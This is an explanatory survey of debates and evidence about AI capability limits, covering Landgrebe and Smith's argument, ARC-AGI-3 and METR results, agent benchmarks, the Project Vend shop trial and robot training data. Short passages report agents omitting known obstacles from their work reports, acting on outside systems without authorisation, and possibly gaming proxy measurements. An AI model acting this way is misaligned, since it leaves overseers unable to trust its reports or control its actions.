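In the technical sense used here, complex systems gain and lose parts, and the parts change how they interact. Energy from outside keeps the systems from reaching equilibrium. Their boundaries shift, and tiny differences at the start can have large effects later. They are also non-ergodic, meaning that an average over time in one case can differ from the average over many cases.

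*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates the last property with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, so the average over all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9. A player who starts with $100 and wins ten of twenty rounds ends with $35, while the average over all players is $265, because a few very lucky players pull it up.

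However, a program could easily learn this game. The multipliers and the odds never change, so the program could learn them from a few hundred recorded rounds and then calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is simpler than real complex systems. Even so, it shows that their third step doesn't follow from their second, because a non-ergodic process can follow a stable rule. The third step also requires the rules themselves to keep changing in ways that earlier data don't reveal.

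Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that a low training loss doesn't guarantee that a model will work on cases from a different distribution. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the model will fail. People also have only past experience to go on, including their species' evolutionary past, and they often cope with new cases. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation". If so, the difference between people and machines lies in the brain, and the lack of a stable distribution can't fully explain why machines would fail where people succeed.

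They have a better answer to the claim that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem behind this claim shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it assumes a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs. They also address the argument that computers could simulate the brain because it obeys the laws of physics. They accept that the brain obeys those laws, but object that nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 particles. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but nobody trains language models that way.

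Landgrebe and Smith stress that benchmark questions have leaked into training data, which inflates scores. They also cite OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model often failed, 59.4% of which had serious flaws. Some of those flaws made the tests reject correct solutions, which would have lowered scores. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

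They do make a testable prediction, that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long prompt is a new sequence. GPT-5.1's successes on CL-bench, which tests models on unfamiliar documents, are also evidence against it. The model's many failures there fit a weaker prediction, that models handle new material less reliably than familiar material. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games designed to be unfamiliar, is a more direct test.

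### Acting without a full model

The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, asks what it means to cope with a complex system such as a hurricane. If it means doing as well as someone who could predict the storm accurately, people don't cope either. If rough forecasts are enough, a machine can use them too, and the computer models that produce them are already the best tools people have. In both cases, a machine doesn't need a complete model to cope as well as people do.

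Simon makes a similar point about imitating the brain. A weather model may not predict where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but it can generate realistic hurricanes. Likewise, a general AI would need to behave at a human standard, but it would not need to predict what a particular person will do next. Simon adds that nobody has yet shown that such a system can be built. His argument rebuts a supposed proof that it is impossible, but does not show that attempts to build it are likely to succeed.

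In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that Landgrebe and Smith have found at most a practical limit of current mathematics. They say that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, but they don't prove that no other type is possible. He also objects to their demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People drive without any such proof, so the sensible comparison is the total number of serious accidents.

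Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never required perfection, and that nobody can produce the necessary model at any level of exactness. This makes their position easier to test, since even a rough model would count against it if it performed well enough.

How accurate a model must be depends on the decision. Suppose getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella. You should then carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, so a forecast of 50% leads to the right choice even if the true chance is 80%. A stock trader has much less room for error. If a share costs $100 and the trader predicts it will rise to $101, a 2% error can turn the expected profit into a loss. Acting well in a complex system doesn't require modelling it fully, but some tasks need more accuracy than anyone can obtain.

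Probabilities make it possible to act on partial knowledge. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) argues that machine learning succeeds partly because models output probabilities instead of a single answer. His main theorem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. He proves that if an efficient model predicts such strings at least as well as blind guessing does, its probabilities must be almost the same as those of blind guessing.

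For example, a 256-bit seed may generate a string of 1,000 bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could use this hidden structure, leaving only 256 bits unpredictable. An efficient model can't find the structure, so it treats all 1,000 bits as coin tosses. Its uncertainty is justified, but it has learned nothing that helps it predict the next bit. The theorem therefore explains how a model can represent complexity it can't work out, but not how it could cope with that complexity. Fortnow also assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which Landgrebe and Smith deny exists. He notes that no efficient training method can find the best model in every case.

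Most of the world has more usable structure than a pseudorandom string. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) uses this fact to challenge a different argument, which claims to prove that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. That argument allows almost any pattern of situations and responses, but real situations and human responses are highly structured. Such structure can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, as with the earlier rule for accepting forms.

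### Distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith are on firmer ground when they warn that a model may meet cases its training left out. We can calculate how much a difference between training and use can cost. Suppose no kind of case is more than w times as common in use as it was in training, and the right answer to each case stays the same. Then a model's average loss, if losses are never negative, obeys

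$$R_{\text{use}}(f)\le w\,R_{\text{train}}(f)$$

A vision system that misreads 1% of scenes in training will misread at most 10% in use if w is 10. But if a kind of scene never appeared in training, no finite w exists, so the formula gives no limit. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) mentions a car's vision system that was trained in cities and failed to recognise a lorry crossing a country road. A system may still handle a new scene that resembles familiar ones, depending on which resemblances it has learned to use.

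A different kind of shift changes the right answer. When a company revises its refund policy, staff may have to refuse a request they used to approve. The bound doesn't apply to this kind of shift, because training data from before the change contain the old answer. More of the same data would only reinforce it.

Pretraining on varied text reduces the first problem because it leaves out fewer kinds of cases. It helps less with the second, although a user can put the new policy in the prompt. A change that nobody has noticed or written down is harder to handle, because the model has to detect it from results.

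### Learning after deployment

Continual learning is the usual proposal for dealing with a changing world. The system continues to update its weights from experience after its release, instead of keeping them fixed until its developers train a new version. Fixed weights, however, let developers test a model once and know that every user has the same one. They also protect the model from forgetting what it has already learned.

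A small spam filter shows why forgetting occurs. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, and the total should be 1 for spam and 0 for a genuine message. "Free" and "prize" each have a weight of 0.5, so a fraudulent message with both words correctly scores 1. The user then takes a job at a charity and receives many genuine messages that contain "free" but not "prize". Training on these alone lowers the weight of "free" to 0. The filter now scores the new messages correctly, but it gives the earlier fraudulent message only 0.5.

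Weights of 0 for "free" and 1 for "prize" would let the filter classify every message correctly, old and new. But the new messages never contain "prize", so training on them can't raise its weight. In a large network, nearly every skill shares weights with others, so training on a narrow new task can damage many of those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem in the filter, because the old fraud examples raise the weight of "prize". Developers then have to store old data and decide what to repeat. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) treats this choice as central, since a small agent can't store everything and must select what to take in, keep and discard. It also criticises existing tests of continual learning for changing the data in unnatural ways, so success on them may not carry over to real use.

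The Future Learning Collective point out that the loss used in ordinary training doesn't account for time, even in versions that allow for a difference between training and use. Such a loss doesn't reward a model for preparing for the future, for example by keeping an old skill that may be useful again. They contrast this with western scrub-jays, birds that use what happened to earlier food stores to protect food they will need later, and stop storing it in places where the weather spoils it or rivals steal it.

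### Long context as a substitute

If a model could keep its whole working history in the prompt, it might not need to change its weights. Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the hope of people who expect current methods to be enough. New employees often take six months to become productive, and a large enough context could hold a record of those six months.

He objects that this takes too much memory. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in the context. These take up 320 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its weights take up 0.075 bits per token of training text, so the context uses about 35 million times as much storage per token.

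An agent that handles a million tokens per working day would need 40 terabytes of storage for six months of work, or about 125 working days. That is nearly 300 times the size of the model. Newer designs need much less, and Patel lists several ways to compress the store. His ratio also compares storage space, which isn't the same as what the model has learned. Storage is therefore a weaker objection than it looks, and it may weaken further.

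His other objection is that people learn a job by compressing their experience into a few lessons and discarding the rest, which he thinks helps them to generalise. An agent can write itself notes, but Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try the instrument once and leave written advice for the next. The comparison works for physical skills, but much office knowledge, such as who approves an invoice, fits easily in a note.

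A model can pick up a fact from one mention in its prompt, but learning it by updating the weights usually takes many examples. This is why online learning has so far worked mainly where millions of users teach a model the same thing, as with Cursor's autocomplete. A model learning one company's habits would have far less data to train on.

### Three views of what is missing

Patel favours on-policy self-distillation, a method meant to combine the two kinds of learning. It uses two copies of a model: a teacher with the full record of a long session in its context, and a student without it. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives the correct name of a company form a probability of 90% and the student gives it 10%, the update raises the student's figure. Eventually the student should produce the name without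 the record.

This gives feedback on every token and needs no separate program to check the result. But the student can learn only what the teacher picked up in context, including its mistakes. Once the student makes an error, the teacher's feedback on the rest of the attempt is of little use. Patel thinks having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onward could fix this.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. He cites EfficientZero, which probably beat novice players at Atari games after two hours of real play, because it also took dozens of imagined steps for each real one. A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down and, if the week went well, absorb what it had learned. He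 cites no trial of the whole scheme.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton focus more on where the training signal comes from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation and human ratings limit a system to what people already know. They want agents to learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-made mathematical proofs and generated 100 million more, with a program checking each step. But mathematics is an ideal repeatable environment, so AlphaProof's success is little evidence about learning from slow and costly events. Zhu and Van Roy's proof supports the general idea that an agent can keep learning from rewards indefinitely, but only in an artificial world that stays the same.

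Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the mistake came earlier, with the decision to build intelligence on predicting text. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that machines learn how the world works largely from video and other sensory data. His system would predict general features of what happens next instead of every detail, much as a person can predict that a car will turn a corner but not how each leaf beside the road will move. It would plan by using these predictions to compare possible actions. Patel's "dreaming" also requires such a model of the world, so the two proposals could support each other.

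All three proposals address a world that changes or is too large to represent, but they help less when people haven't settled on a goal. Patel's agent depends on its user's verdict at the end of the week. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and the system could turn it into measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep. Someone still has to judge whether those measurements capture what the user wanted, and an agent that learns from them for years has plenty of time to find ways to improve them without giving the user what they wanted.

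## How far AI agents get in unfamiliar software and online work

People can also set an exact goal and withhold it from the agent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems handle new problems, did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. If trained systems can do only the kinds of things they met in training, they should fail at these games.

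### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or select a cell, and nothing happens until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, fall and bump into each other. The first level of each game is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

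The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

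The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it stayed in the set only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. The figure therefore means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person can't necessarily solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a middling human player among those who finished a level took h actions and the agent took a, the agent's score for that level is

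$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small allowance for beating the human pace. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and the test stops an agent that takes more than five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an agent that clears only the first level at human pace scores 6.7% for the game.

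When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It would have scored about the same by clearing only the first level, at human pace, in four of the 55 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, The Decoder reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, up from the previous record of 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

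### Why the same model has two scores

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is a program that sends the model each new screen, carries out the move it chooses and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. The same model can therefore see much more of a game's history with one harness than with another.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), written after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, identifies two problems with the official harness of the time. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens, while one level of a public game takes a person about 50 moves.

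OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and replaced old history with a summary (compaction). With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from logs of human play that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games. Both runs used the same model and games, so the comparison is good evidence that memory made a large difference. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on public games as a measure of progress.

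ARC Prize replied that official scores use one setup for every company so that the comparison is fair, The Decoder reported. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as the model's developer intended.

| Model | Tested by | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
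|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report on the foundation's annual results.

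Better memory helped GPT-6 Astra much more than longer reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also faster and cheaper. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out the games but often failed to write down everything it would need later.

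Only scores in the Standard column can be compared between models or over time. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the Standard harness, the best score still rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months.

The adapter score, however, is more relevant to whether trained systems can master unfamiliar games at all. Its settings aren't specific to these games, since OpenAI uses the same ones in its chat and coding products. By contrast, in one test by the foundation, a harness that contained a strategy for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

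### What the games test

Counting actions shows how much experience a player needs, which earlier comparisons of people and models didn't measure. Both people and models are new to the game, and every exploratory move counts toward their totals. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency even after models began to finish the games.

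Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It reduced each screen to a compact code that recorded where objects were, which control moved each one and what to do next. In another setup, where it could write and run programs, it built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with the screen.

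Despite its advantage in actions, the 99.9% run cost more than the human testers. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the testers were paid roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The comparison also leaves out any advantage people have from thinking less between moves.

It isn't clear how much of the models' early trouble came from discovering rules and how much from reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games made to resemble public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private set, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, the result suggests that the March scores understated models' ability to discover rules.

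The foundation had concluded at launch that neither the grids nor its interface held models back, since some could solve a game when a harness supplied the right strategy. That shows only that a model can read the screen well enough to follow a plan. Poor memory may still have kept models from working out the plan themselves, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that it did.

Developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation's paper suggests that a model could generate many such puzzles and train on its own checked solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the numbers that the benchmark assigns to colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them.

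ARC-AGI-3 games are verifiable and repeatable, so developers could make practice games too. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but someone who knows the format could still prepare for it. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition, which is open to systems built for these games, with 72.56%. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Specialised preparation can achieve a lot, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra had any.

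Even if Astra practised on similar games, it still had to discover the rules and goal of each new one. That counts against the strict view that a model fails whenever the particular task is absent from its training data. If it did practise on them, a weaker view could still be true, that the kind of task must be familiar. The games are also far simpler than most work. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, each has a definite way to win, and a failed attempt harms nobody. For such reasons, ARC Prize says they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

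Gary Marcus, the critic who proposed Apollo 13 as a test case, had a similar reaction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the system impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games. But he did not know how robust this ability was, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

### How long a software task can be

Games that take minutes provide little information about jobs that take days. METR measures how long a task models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. The horizon uses human time to measure a task's difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

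METR combined two existing collections of software and research tasks with 66 shorter new ones, and timed people with relevant expertise on them. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model then attempted every task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to the results, which we can write as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 90% only on tasks shorter than about 1 hour 50 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore look at a much shorter horizon than the 50% horizon.

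The paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

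METR gives no exact value for Mythos Preview because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in its original collection took people about that long. Beyond this point, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve and on a few results from the longest tasks. In a simplified example where b stays at 1, a model that solves three out of five 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 24 hours. Solving four out of five raises it to 64 hours, so one more solved task more than doubles the estimate. METR also did not consider its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

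The tasks also come from fields in which models do unusually well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other kinds of work, often using less reliable data. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions, but were growing at a similar rate. The shortage of realistic places to practise, described earlier, may be one reason for the gap.

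### Messy work and usable work

METR's tasks are neater than most jobs. The time-horizon paper lists 16 features that make a task messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, irreversible mistakes, and unstated success criteria. Models did worse on messier tasks than on neater ones of the same length, but they improved on both at similar rates, so messiness didn't appear to impose a fixed limit. However, none of METR's tasks had more than eight of these features, and METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

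Automatic scoring also misses some of what people want. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its work passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use, because they lacked adequate documentation or tests of their own, or the code was hard to maintain. The sample is small and the model is old.

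METR repeated the exercise with more recent agents in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Better models had narrowed the gap but not closed it. The agents' difficulty was partly that the tests covered only some of what the maintainers expected, which included standards for documentation and style. In principle, developers can train agents on a fuller standard by having a judge apply a rubric.

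OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on longer tasks in ordinary computer applications. In June 2026, the full-completion rate was 20.6%. Later results on this benchmark include partial credit, so they don't show whether that rate has improved.

Partial credit also makes newer figures for office work harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. The scores include partial credit and cover different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable. They are therefore weak evidence about which model is better, and even weaker evidence about how many assignments either would finish.

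On a more demanding measure from the same launch, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. The questions require finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy per attempt. This is useful to an analyst who checks the answers, but risky in a long project where each figure feeds into the next.

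### How much supervision agents need

In September 2026, OpenAI said that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A success rate alone can hide this help. A developer who corrects an agent's mistaken assumption after an hour may save the rest of the day's work. The company can reasonably count the task as a success, but that success is not evidence that the agent could have done the task alone. OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks, and its definition of intervention may include anything from answering a brief question to repairing the result.

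Supervision works best when agents report their problems. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Someone who delegates a long task usually relies on that report to decide what to check, so if it omits an obstacle, a fault that would have taken minutes to fix can go unnoticed.

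Agents can also do more than their supervisors intended. In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted on live outside systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence of which systems agents can reach, but not of how reliably they do the work people give them.

### Freelance projects and shops

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, comes closer to open-ended work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

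That figure predates the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't show what agents can do now. It does show how much results can differ between tests. In the same year, models did well on many benchmarks of professional knowledge, but a finished project also requires consistent files, visual judgement and attention to everything in the brief. The projects are also more clearly specified than much real freelance work, since the agent receives the full brief at the start and doesn't have to talk to a client to find out what they want.

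Running a shop takes weeks of decisions, and the results of each affect the next. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. The model sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

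Anthropic later ran a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and the business was mostly profitable. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Similarly, GPT-5.1 completed more CL-bench tasks when it had to list the rules first. In both cases, part of the problem had been that the model did not apply information it could easily have obtained. People still had to step in during the second phase, particularly when customers tried to mislead the agent.

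Andon Labs, which helped to run the shop, also built a simulated one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent starts with $500, orders goods by email and pays a daily fee for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but in the worst of its five runs it finished with less than $500. Some agents misread a delivery date and never recovered, even though they had plenty of room left in their context. Average earnings were therefore a poor guide to how any single run would go.

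The simulation leaves out much of what makes a business difficult. It generates customers in a fixed way, and researchers can restart it as often as they like, so developers could train on it directly. In December 2026, the website that published Faisal's article reported on a trial in which AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money. Three days is too short to judge a business, because most new ones spend money before they earn any. The trial provides no evidence that agents can run a company unaided, but a fair test would have to last months and include people starting similar businesses with the same funds.

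### Research without a fixed answer

Scientific research is open-ended in another way, because researchers must choose what to measure and decide whether a result is interesting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

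Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. Authors who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach, but they are also best placed to notice when an experiment doesn't address the question. The split between engineering and research judgement fits the earlier evidence that models improve most readily at work a program can check.

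## How far robots and driverless cars get in the physical world

AI agents have improved fastest at work that a program can check and that developers can repeat as often as they like. Physical work rarely allows either. A robot arm makes one attempt at a time, at the speed of its motors, and someone has to put everything back before the next. Attempts also wear out gears, break dishes and can injure people. Robots also lack a ready source of training data comparable to the web. People wrote billions of pages for their own reasons that programs can now read, but nobody had a reason to record what each muscle of a hand does while it peels a potato.

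### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have far less training data than chatbots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimated in a *Science Robotics* editorial that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model (*Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg, 2025). The largest robot data set then reported held about one year of recordings, which many robots working at once had collected in less than a year. People steered the robots by remote control while cameras filmed and the robots logged the position of every joint. At a rate of one year of data per year, collecting a robot data set as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years.

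The last step assumes that collection never speeds up. If the total doubled every year, closing the gap would take about 17 years, and growth has been faster than that. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or 31 years. *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk's report from a robotics conference in November 2026, describes a Chinese firm, Maniformer, that had gathered over a million hours, or over 114 years, since its founding that February. That shrinks Goldberg's gap from 100,000-fold to under 900-fold. Maniformer pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its grippers. At that price, 100,000 years of data would cost about $10.5 billion, which is expensive, but the largest technology companies could afford it.

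Hours of data are a crude measure, though. A person holding a gripper or wearing a camera records hand movements, which someone still has to convert into commands for a particular robot. Variety also matters more than volume. Goldberg notes that factories run thousands of robots around the clock, but a general model would learn very little from recordings of the same weld repeated all day. He also rules out online video as an easy substitute. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but nobody can reliably recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers from two-dimensional video.

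His own solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs first, using conventional engineering wherever learning isn't reliable enough, and to collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics' machines had gathered 22 years of data this way in four years, and the company has since claimed over 250,000 production hours and 150 million packages. The machines' actions have real physical consequences, but nearly all of them involve picking up parcels.

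In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't enabled models to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same arms. The person has a lifetime of experience handling objects, but the comparison still suggests that software limits these robots more than their hardware does, at least for tasks that a remote operator can complete.

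### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that firms such as Tesla and Figure are collecting the wrong data by training humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and video doesn't capture what they sense.

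He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match and takes about four times as long to light one. The task therefore doesn't require feeling in the fingertips, but she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which is more than a camera provides.

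Robot companies hope to copy the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks's broader argument is that engineers first put the data for each of these into a form that suited the problem, although the systems seem to learn directly from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone research, and language models receive text already divided into tokens. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the people he criticises.

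Brooks's argument is about missing measurements, which better sensors could supply. He himself praises an MIT device that records a robot hand's touch readings while a person guides the hand. NVIDIA's *R²D²* (2025) describes a system for two-handed assembly that learned from 30 real episodes and then practised in a simulation that included touch. The extra practice improved real-world success by about 20% for a version with only cameras and about 40% for one that also had touch sensors. These results support Brooks's view that touch matters, but they also show that developers can already record and simulate some touch data.

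### From camera images to motor commands

The leading type of learned robot controller is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, describe it as a model that combines several kinds of input with the generation of actions. A typical one works like this:

1. It cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It treats the words of an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", in the same way.
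2. A network that has usually already trained on pictures and text from the web processes all of this together with the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. The network puts out the next second or so of movement. For one arm, each step might consist of seven numbers: three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the gripper.
4. The robot carries out part of this plan, takes new pictures and starts again.

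Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) divide the range of each of the seven numbers in a robot action into 256 levels and predict the numbers one at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. This way, they don't have to choose among all of the roughly 7 × 10^16 possible combinations for a single step at once.

Training is mostly supervised learning from demonstrations. In the simplest version, the training program minimises

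$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(o_t,\ell)-a_t\rVert^2\right]$$

where o_t is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, a_t is the demonstrator's movement and π is the model. This loss causes trouble when there are two good answers. Suppose half the demonstrators pass 10 centimetres to the left of a vase and half pass 10 centimetres to the right. The average error is lowest for a path straight through the vase. Diffusion policies avoid this by starting from random movements and refining them in stages until they resemble one of the demonstrated paths, so the robot picks a side.

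A robot trained on demonstrations can also drift off course. If it has a 1% chance each second of getting into a position that no demonstration covered, it has a 45% chance of doing so within a minute, and from there it may drift further. The usual remedy, called DAgger, is to let the robot run, have a person show the right action in the situations it reaches, and train it again. This works, but it takes more human time for every task.

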